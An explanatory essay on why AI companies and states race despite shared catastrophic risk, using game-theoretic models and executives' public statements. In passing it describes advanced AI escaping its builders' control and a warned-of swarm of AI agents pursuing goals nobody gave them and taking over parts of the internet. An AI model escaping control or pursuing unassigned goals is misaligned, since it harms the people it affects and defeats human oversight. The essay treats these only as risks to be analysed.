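# Why AI Developers and States Race Despite a Shared Risk

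## Why racing under a shared risk needs explaining

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states develop artificial intelligence faster, or with less care, than each would choose if it had no rival. Several leaders of the top AI companies think the technology could ruin everyone, no matter who finishes first. They fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks, or the systems that come after it, could escape their builders' control. Economists and political scientists have tried to explain why anyone would run such a race. Much of their work treats the racers as rational, meaning that each picks the best option given what it wants and believes.

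Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, discussed the problem at Davos in January 2026, on a panel about what follows AGI. Hassabis said a "slightly slower pace" than he was predicting might be good, so that society could get the change right, but that it would take coordination. Amodei, who thought AI might surpass humans at everything within one to two years, said he wished Hassabis's guess of five to ten were true. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him he could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow.

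Hassabis went further in a separate interview that week. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause, meaning a halt to the development of bigger models, if every other big AI company were willing to pause (pacing means slowing development so that safety work keeps up). "I think so," he replied, as quoted in Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards. *Which AI Titan should you root for?* remarks that this is easy to say while nobody expects the rivals to agree. That seems right, so the Davos remarks are limited evidence of what either man would do.

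A line from the panel, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world," is often attributed to Amodei, for instance in Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. The Forum's transcript and the one accompanying Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attribute it to Hassabis. The difference matters little, since Amodei had already said he would like more time.

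### An agreement that ought to exist

If the two executives are right that racing raises the chance of a catastrophe that spares no one, then racing endangers every racer, including the winner. The racers could in principle agree now to divide markets, profits and power the way the race eventually would, and develop the technology with more care. Each would expect the same share as from racing, with a smaller chance of ruin. An explanation of the race therefore has to show why they don't make this agreement.

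Students of war have long worked on the same puzzle, and the political scientist James Fearon gave it its best-known form. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that wars recur even though they destroy lives and resources. As long as both sides lose something by fighting, both would have done better to reach the final settlement without the war, even if the victor gained more than it lost. Both sides also know beforehand that fighting will bring losses, so the puzzle is why they do not settle first.

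Several familiar explanations do not meet that standard. One is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could enforce their agreements. Anarchy explains why states are free to use force, but Fearon points out that it does not yet explain why two of them would fight rather than make a less damaging deal. Another is that states go to war when they expect to gain more than they lose. Both sides may expect this and still have an incentive to avoid the losses. People make similar arguments about AI when they say that there is no world government to stop the race, or that the prize is worth the danger. Neither argument explains why the racers cannot share the prize and avoid the danger. Amodei's point about enforcement is a better start, but a full explanation would have to identify who would break a slowdown, when, and what that party would gain by it.

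Fearon accepts three answers as logically sound:

- **Private information.** Each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to misrepresent them to get better terms, so the two may miss a deal that both would prefer.
- **Commitment problems.** A deal that both prefer to fighting fails because at least one side would have an incentive to break it and cannot bind itself not to.
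- **Indivisible stakes.** Some prizes, such as a throne, may admit no compromise that both sides prefer to a fight.

He finds indivisible stakes the least compelling, since the parties can usually make side payments, link the dispute to other issues or take turns.

War is an imperfect model for an AI race. Armies are almost certain to harm each other, while AI developers expose each other to a chance of disaster that nobody has measured. A developer who thinks that chance is tiny sees almost no reason to bargain. War also differs in that a state can usually end the fighting by giving in, whereas a company that stops developing AI is still exposed to whatever its rival builds. The economic model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the danger disappears only when every firm has stopped.

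### Two games in one table

Game theory has a few terms for situations like this, and one table is enough to explain them. Two developers, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, whether to restrain themselves or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, using invented numbers.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| **A races** | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

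If both developers race, each gets 1, because they compete for the prize and run a high risk. If only one restrains itself, it gets 0, because it loses the market and still faces the danger its rival creates. The rival that races gets T, which shrinks as q grows, where q is the probability that an advanced AI escapes its builder's control and ruins all parties.

A *best response* is the choice that gives a party the best outcome, given what the other party does. A *dominant strategy* is a best response to every choice the other party might make. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices, each a best response to the other, so neither party can do better by changing only its own choice.

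Suppose T is 4. If B restrains itself, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. Racing is dominant for A, and the same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had restrained themselves. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust does not help here, because A would race even if it were certain that B would restrain itself.

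Now suppose T is 2, perhaps because the danger of racing outweighs the gain from winning. A's best response to restraint is now restraint (3 against 2), but its best response to racing is still racing (1 against 0), so neither strategy is dominant. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and there is a third in which both choose at random. This game is called the *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

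In a stag hunt, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let p be the probability A assigns to B's restraint. On average, restraint pays A 3p and racing pays 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, so restraint is better only when p is above one half. A developer that would gladly join a mutual halt will therefore race if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to race. If T is 4, racing pays 3p + 1 on average, which is 1 more than restraint whatever A believes.

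Transformer called the executives' position a prisoner's dilemma because each would prefer to slow down but none will do so alone. That also describes a stag hunt. In both games, mutual restraint beats mutual racing and nobody wants to be the only one restrained. The games differ in what a company would do once its rivals had really stopped, and Hassabis's "I think so" settles that only if we believe him. Fudenberg and Koh think the answer depends on how large the risk is relative to the profit from further development. When the risk is low, a firm continues whatever its rival does, but when it is high, the firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. To stop racing, companies in a stag hunt need only assurance about each other, while those in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes their payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

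The table also has no row for signing a contract, which is the option Fearon cares about most. If a court would enforce the contract, both developers would sign it at T = 4 and get a payoff of 3 each. Calling the race a prisoner's dilemma assumes that no such contract exists, so we still need a separate explanation of why it doesn't.

### Knowing the risk, knowing the rival and seeing the rival

When people say that the racers "understand the risk", as they often do, this covers only q, and the executives claim to know less about q than one might expect. At an event in Paris in 2025, according to a transcript in the newsletter A Letter a Day, Amodei said that nobody knew for sure how real the risks were, and that evidence perhaps ten times stronger was needed. At Davos, Hassabis called technical safety a "very tractable problem" given enough time and space, but said it would be much harder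 if projects race each other. On that view, q depends partly on whether they race.

A developer can know q exactly and still not know what its rival wants. Game theorists call information *complete* when every party knows every party's options and payoffs, and everyone knows that everyone knows them. Suppose A and B both have T = 2 and agree on the exact value of q, but A wrongly suspects that B cares enough about winning to have a T of 4. If A thinks this is more likely than not, p falls below one half and A races.

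The problem can also arise from what A believes about B's beliefs. Suppose A is sure that B's number is 2, but believes that B has this suspicion about A. Then A expects B to race, and races too, even though both are right about the catastrophe, as they were in the previous case. This is why theorists insist on *common knowledge*, which is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end.

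Another factor is *monitoring*, which is whether and how quickly each party can learn that a rival has stopped or slowed. The table leaves this out because both parties choose only once, at the same time. Real developers can change course any week, so an offer to stop if the other stops is only as useful as each side's ability to see what the other is doing. Two companies might know each other's payoffs but not whether the other is training a new model. Fudenberg and Koh first assume perfect monitoring, where each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and common knowledge that both firms are rational. They then relax these two assumptions in turn.

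### Who is racing

The actual race has more than the two players in the table. Fortune (2026) printed remarks from a discussion about Hassabis and DeepMind in which the speaker counted "five or six" other leaders, plus China and the Chinese labs. Companies compete with each other, and the United States competes with China, partly through the same companies. Amodei treats these as separate problems. His complaint about enforcement concerned China. He said at Davos that if the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was "very confident" the two could work that out. His chip policy amounts to a proposal to remove China from the race. Hassabis wants the whole world in the agreement, which is harder to negotiate.

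Most of the models treat each company or state as a unitary actor, meaning a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs. Fearon concedes in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject. He sets aside cases in which leaders benefit from war while the population suffers from it, though he considers them very important in practice.

The assumption is in one respect safer for AI than for war, because a leader can send soldiers to die in his place, while a chief executive would die in a human extinction along with everyone else. It is less safe for smaller harms, such as lost jobs or cyberattacks, which fall mostly on outsiders while a few people get the wealth and status that come with winning. It is also less safe where the person who talks about slowing down doesn't make the final decision. DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet,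 and Hassabis's preferences are not Alphabet's policy.

The assumption fits states even less well. In the week of the Davos meeting, Transformer reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill to give Congress oversight of chip exports, after a fight between its sponsor, Brian Mast, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. On the panel, Minton Beddoes described American policy towards China as going as fast as possible while selling it chips. She mentioned the administration's reason for the sales, which is to bind China into American supply chains. A single clear-headed actor might combine the two policies for such a reason, but the combination looks at least as much like the result of different parts of the government pursuing different goals.

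Still, the assumption is useful for isolating the question of whether racing requires a mistake or can occur among parties who all understand the risk. Some explanations of the race depend on someone being wrong, such as a developer that overestimates its ability to control what it builds. If these explanations are correct, better evidence about the danger should slow the race by itself. In other explanations, the parties agree on q and know each other's payoffs, but race anyway because they cannot make binding promises or because neither can tell whether the other has stopped. In that case, they would keep racing even if everyone were convinced of the danger.

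## When the payoffs favour racing and when they favour restraint

Whether two developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on T, the payoff from racing while the rival holds back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, derives T from the stakes. Racing here means building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), and restraint means not building it. If neither side builds it, nothing changes and both get 0. If at least one side builds it, the first to succeed loses control of the AI with probability q, in which case each side loses D. Otherwise, the first to succeed gains W and its rival loses W. If both build it, each has an even chance of being first.

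A developer that builds while its rival holds back therefore gets, on average,

T = (1 − q)W − qD.

Holding back would give it 0, so building pays only if (1 − q)W is larger than qD, which is the same as

q < W / (W + D).

If the rival builds, a developer does better by building too, unless catastrophe is certain (q = 1). Joining in doesn't change the risk of catastrophe, and it gives the developer an even chance of winning instead of a certain defeat. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when q is below the threshold, because building is the dominant strategy, and a stag hunt when q is above it.

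Suppose W is 1 and D is 9, so catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is then 10 percent. The table shows developer A's payoffs for one value of q below the threshold and one above it.

| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither builds** | 0 | 0 |
| **Only A builds** | 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 | 0.80 − 1.80 = −1.00 |
| **Both build** | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| **Only B builds** | −0.95 − 0.45 = −1.40 | −0.80 − 1.80 = −2.60 |

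At a 5 percent risk, each developer gets 0.50 by building alone and 0 if both hold back, so both build and each gets −0.45. At 20 percent, building alone is worse than mutual restraint, so a developer that was sure its rival would hold back would do the same. If it expects its rival to build, it still builds, because building gives it −1.80 and holding back gives it −2.60.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of D to W. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1 percent, and if the two are equal it is 50 percent. The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who had argued on social media that holding back is too risky unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, that requires catastrophe to be no worse than winning is good. The essay calls a ratio of nine conservative, because doom probably means extinction, but nobody has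 measured the ratio. A ratio of nine puts the threshold at 10 percent, so Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put q at 10 percent or more, would be at or above it. Other company heads decline to give a number.

### How much trust a stag hunt needs

Mutual building is still an equilibrium above the threshold, so crossing it does not end the race. Let p again be the probability that A assigns to B's restraint. At q = 20 percent, A's expected payoff is −2.6(1 − p) from holding back and −p − 1.8(1 − p) from building. These are equal at p = 0.8/1.8, so A should hold back only if it is more than about 44 percent sure that B will. In general, p has to exceed (1 − q)W/(qD), which is 81 percent at q = 12 percent and 11 percent at q = 50 percent. Two developers who agree that the risk is slightly above the threshold will therefore race unless each is almost certain that the other will hold back.

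The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be for A to lose to B, even though people who defend racing talk mostly about that. It compares what A gets if both hold back with what A gets if it builds alone, and A does not lose to B in either case, so a worse defeat changes neither payoff. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this point against Ash. The point also bears on a 2024 claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that any arms control agreement around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because of the incentive to race ahead and "the fear that others will act on this incentive".

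His point about fear still holds, because a developer needs more trust in its rival when losing would be worse. If q stays at 20 percent and W at 1, but the loss from defeat rises from 1 to 5, A has to be 71 percent sure of B's restraint. If defeat is as bad as catastrophe, at 9, the figure is 80 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. In this game, officials who expected the rival to build could make that choice even if they judged the risk correctly.

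Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from that fear in *The Manhattan Trap*. They ask what follows if advocates of an American race to superintelligence are right that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. An AI able to overcome a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that lost control of it. Rivals would have reason to attack the project's data centres and chip factories before it succeeded, even at some risk of nuclear war. If it did succeed, the few people running it could overpower their own country's institutions, including the democracy that the advocates want to defend. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt.

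They add that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be enough, but their own examples conflict on this point. Their illustrative payoffs, read in the order their argument requires, are 10 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for a race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for the state it leaves behind. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it is more than 11 percent sure that its rival will cooperate. In another example, the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control if it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build if it does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be over 90 percent sure that China would not build.

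The risks of war and of a coup at home would lower that figure. If all the dangers of building came to 50 percent, a state would need to be only 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back. But Katzke and Futerman do not estimate these dangers, including the likelihood of a loss of control. They also argue that the worse a race is compared with mutual restraint, the less trust states need to hold back. This is true only of damage that a state can avoid by staying out, not of damage that the rival's project would do anyway.

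*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. This effect is plausible, but it requires rivals who can observe and respond to each other, which is impossible in a game where both sides choose once and at the same time.

### When a second racer adds to the danger

The threshold model uses the same q whether one side builds or both do, because it assumes that the first superintelligence would defeat any later one or prevent it from appearing, so it only matters whether the winner keeps control. But if Hassabis is right that racing makes safety harder, the risk is higher when both build than when one builds alone.

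If B holds back, A's choice depends only on the risk with one builder, so the 10 percent threshold applies to that risk. The risk with two builders affects A's reply if B builds. Suppose the risk is 5 percent with one builder and 20 percent with two. A still gets 0.50 by building alone, but if B builds, A gets −1.80 by joining in and −1.40 by staying out. Game theorists call this *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In equilibrium one side builds and the other does not, but each wants to be the builder, so they may still race while each waits for the other to give way.

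If the risk is instead 20 percent with one builder and 30 percent with two, A gets −2.70 by joining B and −2.60 by staying out, so holding back is best whatever B does and the race disappears. This happens once the second builder adds about nine percentage points to the risk. If each project had its own independent 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe, the combined risk would be 36 percent, so the second builder would add 16 points. The author's reply to a comment on the essay accepts that if the loser's AI could also cause doom, restraint would be the only equilibrium across the upper range of q.

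Racing therefore looks unavoidable between rivals mainly because, in the original model, A cannot reduce the danger by staying out, so the danger cancels out of A's decision. The model of preemption in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) depends on the same cancellation. A developer that thinks its own project makes the world noticeably less safe has a reason to stop even if its rival continues. But a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival will conclude that it should race, to keep the less careful rival from winning.

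### Restraint that still leaves a winner

So far, restraint has meant that nobody builds. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that both keep developing AGI and choose only the pace. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The model assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI. Coming first is worth F and coming second is worth S, both positive. At equal pace each country has an even chance of coming first, but a country that stays at baseline while the other accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, each country's payoff falls by c. Both countries know all of this and agree on the numbers.

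Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(F − S) > c,

and a coordination game if c is larger. That game has the same structure as a stag hunt. Let F be 10, S be 2 and x be 0.2, so that accelerating alone is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 before the cost. Mutual baseline gives each country 6. If c is 1, a country that accelerates alone gets 7.4, so both accelerate and each gets 5. If c is 4, accelerating alone yields only 4.4, so each country stays at baseline as long as it expects the other to.

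In this model, unlike the first, the fear of losing moves the threshold. If c is 2.7 and second place is worth 2, the countries are in a coordination game. Cutting the value of second place to 0.5 turns it into a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual restraint no longer rules out defeat. Each country still has an even chance of coming second, which it can reduce by accelerating.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries play repeated rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Until it does, the countries earn interim returns from lesser progress in AI. Suppose first that each country must keep one pace throughout. With c at 1 and a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, mutual baseline is stable only if it earns a country at least 0.16 more per round than accelerating alone would. At a 50 percent chance, it must earn at least 1.4 more. So when racing for AGI itself is profitable, restraint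 becomes harder to sustain as the chance of AGI per round rises. Accelerating alone may well earn a country more than mutual baseline in the meantime, and then mutual baseline is not stable.

If the countries can respond to each other, each can threaten to accelerate permanently as soon as the other accelerates. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, this threat can sustain restraint as long as, until AGI arrives, both countries get a higher payoff from staying at baseline than from both accelerating. Each country must also be able to detect the other's acceleration. The report does not estimate any of these quantities, so it shows which beliefs would lead to which game, but not which beliefs Washington and Beijing hold.

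*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), also models a contest that a restrained state can win. Two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to maximise safety, which slows them down. The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The other variables are the gap in capability between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win, and a "technological uncertainty" that makes the outcome depend less on capability and speed.

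The paper's appendix gives formulas for how much harm a catastrophe must cause before each state switches from racing to pausing. In one case, the two states are equally capable, the winner's advantage is so large that the loser gets nothing, and uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels plotted. A state that races then beats a pausing rival 82 percent of the time. If the harm from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, each state races whatever the other does (Preemption, in the paper's terms). Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each state matches the other's choice (Trust). Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races (Safe Harmony).

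More uncertainty lowers these limits to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by less, and the racer beats a pausing rival only 68 percent of the time. A smaller winner's advantage also favours restraint.

A wide gap between the states produces a fourth case, Subversion, in which only the weaker state races. Suppose the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice, uncertainty is low, and catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader pauses, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard races, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. Reassuring the laggard that the leader will pause would not help, because the laggard races precisely when it expects a pause.

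The RAND model has no equivalent of Safe Harmony, however high the cost c, as long as accelerating helps a country to come first. Both countries incur c if either accelerates, even if the cautious one wins, so neither can prevent the catastrophe alone. In the moratorium model, the outcome is safe if a pausing state wins. The risk is therefore 15 percent if two equally matched states race, but about 12 percent if only one does, because the cautious state sometimes wins. If the catastrophe would be bad enough, a state gains more from reducing the risk by three points than it loses by being less likely to win. Abraham and colleagues say their results could change if the risk were higher when both countries accelerate than when only one does.

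The argument relies on the 15 percent figure more than the evidence for it justifies. Roussel and colleagues base the figure on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of disaster. The respondents were judging advanced AI in general, but the model needs an estimate of how much racing adds to the risk of careful development. The paper also argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people now see losing control as more harmful than they did before. As evidence it cites open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. These show growing concern, but they are weak evidence of how the leaders who would have to agree to a moratorium weigh catastrophe against defeat. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025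 call for a ban.

### More companies in the race

Companies face several rivals at once. Having more rivals means each company needs more trust that the others will hold back, but it does not change the threshold in the threshold model, because a lone builder has the same payoff however many others hold back. Suppose six developers play the game with q = 20 percent, W = 1 and D = 9. The risk does not depend on how many of them build, and each builder is equally likely to be first. If every rival holds back independently and with the same probability, a developer should hold back only if that probability is above about 84 percent, compared with 44 percent when there is one rival.

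*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that choose how careful to be rather than whether to build. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, the industry spends more of it on speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in doom.

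They also find a critical number of companies above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the company that reaches it. The companies race even then. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that this happens because a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. The same reasoning led A to build at q = 20 percent in the table above, where winning the race against a restrained rival was worth −1.00 on average but staying out while B built was worth −2.60.

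Giving companies more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of doom only when the number of competitors is above the critical number. Below that number, it lowers the risk because companies can put some of the extra resources into safety, so taking resources away from them could make AGI more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see some merit in having fewer companies and giving each more support.

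In an earlier model, one of the three reached the opposite conclusion. Polborn (2025) found that the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are possible in equilibrium, and that additional players make the race less reckless. This is probably because each player's chance of winning the prize shrinks as more join, while the danger to each does not. In the 2026 model, splitting the industry's resources among more players outweighs any such effect. Whether merging AI companies would make the race safer therefore depends on whether a new competitor brings its own resources or takes them from the others.

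### Parties that prefer the race

All of this assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but some may not. Suppose losing does a side no harm, because it also gets the winner's new medicines and cheaper goods. With W at 1 and D at 9, a mutual race is worth (1 − q)/2 − 9q to each side. At q = 2 percent that is 0.31, compared with 0 for mutual restraint, and it stays positive until q reaches about 5.3 percent. Game theorists call this *deadlock*. Both sides race and prefer that to mutual restraint, so there is no missed agreement to explain.

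People who hold this view point to the size of AI's benefits and to what would be lost by waiting for them. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* noted that, for an individual leader, getting superintelligence soon could mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. Developers would suffer in a catastrophe as well as share in the profits, so on this view they already weigh most of what is at stake for everyone. If so, people who want to slow down disagree with developers about the risk or what is worth having. The view also implies that companies will not lobby for rules that slow everyone equally, whereas companies in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt should welcome such rules.

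The argument works better against a permanent halt than against a slower pace. A developer might reject a ban and still want an extra year or two to test a dangerous system before releasing it, if its rivals would wait as well. In the RAND model, mutual baseline beats mutual acceleration for any positive c, however large the benefits of AGI, because one country gets AGI either way. That comparison leaves out any benefits lost to delay, since the countries' choices in the model affect who reaches AGI first but not when. Racing would be better than a slower pace only if the benefits of getting AGI sooner outweighed the added risk.

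The claim that developers already weigh most of the stakes is harder to defend. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the fact that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of average economic output per head. For some 340 million Americans, the total is about $34 trillion. To a company worth $1 trillion that counts only its own value, avoiding the same risk would be worth $10 billion, less than a thousandth as much.

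This affects which game the companies are in. If the worst outcome a company considers is losing everything it owns, D may only equal W, which makes its threshold 50 percent. If the public thinks catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the public's threshold is 1 percent. When the risk is between 1 and 50 percent, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma over a risk that the public would want them to avoid. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop, where a disaster ends the profits of both. If the firms took any of society's losses into account, they would find it easier to sustain a slower pace and would always race under fewer conditions. Governments leave out losses too. If the US government counted every American life in full but no one else's, it would ignore about 95 percent of humanity.

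An agreement among the racers does not remove this problem. Two companies that count only their own losses could agree on a pace that suits them both, keep to it, and still take a risk that the public would refuse.

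## Optimism about controlling advanced AI

Most of the models so far assume that the racers agree on the risk. In practice they disagree widely, and some may be racing because they are optimistic. A developer might think that catastrophe is unlikely, that catastrophe is less likely if it wins the race than if a rival does, or that it will probably win. Each belief makes racing more attractive in a different way.

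The threshold model can separate them. Let W be 1 and D be 9 again. A developer whose rival holds back should then also hold back if the risk is above 10 percent. The table lists what developer A gains by building instead of holding back. The last column shows how sure A must be that B will hold back before A should hold back too.

| A's beliefs | Gain if B holds back | Gain if B builds | Trust A needs |
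|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk is 20% whoever wins, with even odds of winning** | −1.00 | +0.80 | 44% |
| **Risk is only 5%** | +0.50 | +0.95 | A builds anyway |
| **Risk is 20% if A wins but 40% if B wins** | −1.00 | +1.60 | 62% |
| **A has a 90% chance of winning** | −1.00 | +1.44 | 59% |

Only the belief that the risk is low makes A build even when B holds back. A's beliefs about how safely B would build and about its own chances against B matter only if B builds. They can't make A race if it is sure B will hold back, but they raise how confident A must be of that before it holds back too.

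A developer can therefore think the risk is very high and still race because it thinks the risk would be higher if its rival won. Suppose A puts the risk at 50 percent if it wins and 70 percent if B wins. Building alone would give A −4.00, so it would much prefer that nobody built. But if B builds, A gains 1.30 by building too, because it might win and reduce the risk from 70 to 50 percent. A should hold back only if it is at least 25 percent sure that B will too. Conversely, if A put the risk at 20 percent if B wins and more than 36 percent if A itself wins, it should stay out even if B builds.

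*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a similar choice that the physicist Joseph Rotblat faced in 1939. He realised that uranium might make possible a bomb of unprecedented power, thought this threatened mankind and vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, and this set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

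When the risk is low, confidence about winning can also lead developers to refuse a mutual halt. If A puts the risk at 5 percent and its chance of winning at 90 percent, a race is worth +0.31 to A, compared with −0.45 at even odds, and A would refuse the halt. If B is equally confident, B would refuse too. This is *mutual optimism*, in which the parties' hopes are too high to be jointly true, since two developers cannot both have a 90 percent chance of coming first. Above a risk of about 8 percent, even this much confidence would not make A prefer the race to a halt.

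### What company heads and officials have said

Besides the estimates of 10 percent or more from Amodei and Musk, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that the chance of doom is "not zero" and Hassabis as calling it "definitely non-zero" and probably "non-negligible". The essay does not date any of these remarks. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not.

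Their latest warnings are more specific about the danger but contain no probabilities. According to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents pursuing goals nobody gave them could take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, a disaster but not the kind that q measures. Altman told the UN Security Council the same month that AI could advance faster than people can monitor it. In Dublin in October, Hassabis described recent cases of AI agents exploiting security flaws as early warning shots.

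In September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at 10 percent, according to the L'Express article *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité*. The article discusses how anyone could calculate such a probability and reports that people in the AI world have given figures of 0.1, 10 and even 100 percent.

Others reject the warnings. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called the worries "made up", and that the US president and Chinese authorities also dismissed them as fearmongering. China's position is unclear, because Xi Jinping had mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. *The AI Regulation Debate* (TVW, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist,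 thinks that people exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover and that centralised control of AI is the biggest danger.

Surveys suggest that AI researchers are split. In November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median respondent to a survey by the research group AI Impacts saw "something like a 10% chance" that the technology kills everyone if people keep building it. The figure is rough and second-hand, and Scher has a strong view on the subject. His institute warns that building superintelligence with current methods would end in disaster. But the figure fits the survey that Roussel and colleagues used. With D at nine times W, a median of 10 percent would put about half of the researchers on each side of the threshold.

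Someone who agrees with Huang needs no further reason to race. Unless Amodei and Musk think catastrophe is less than nine times as bad as winning is good, a low estimate of the risk cannot fully explain why they race. They must also expect others to build advanced AI anyway, and they may think those others would be more dangerous. Amodei's answer at Davos about "geopolitical adversaries" fits this. Neither the surveys nor the public statements show how much safer each developer thinks it is than its rivals, the information that would matter most here.

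### Why the most optimistic developer sets the pace

If any one of several developers can start a race, the lowest estimate of the risk decides whether it starts. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. In their model, N agents each consider an initiative that would affect everyone, and each acts if it thinks the initiative's value is positive. An agent's estimate is the true value V plus a random error, independent of the others' errors. If V is negative, the chance that a given agent acts by mistake is

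p = 1 − F(−V),

where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the true risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, each developer builds if it estimates the risk at 10 percent or less, and the estimates are normally distributed around the true risk with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A developer then builds if its estimate is at least one standard deviation too low, which happens about 16 percent of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one builds is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58 percent.

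| Number of developers | Chance that at least one builds | Lowest estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 20% |
| 2 | 29% | 14% |
| 3 | 40% | 12% |
| 5 | 58% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 5% |

Each of these developers is as likely to overestimate the risk as to underestimate it, so none is biased. But a single optimistic developer can start building even if all the others are cautious. In the threshold model, the others then do better to build as well, so if they can see the first one start, the chance that all five end up building is also 58 percent.

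Bostrom and colleagues assume that every agent wants what is best for everyone, which probably overstates how altruistic AI companies are. In the threshold model, the winner takes its gain from the loser, so together they gain nothing from a race and bear all of the risk. Self-interest would lead to too much building even if every estimate were perfect, and errors in the estimates make this worse.

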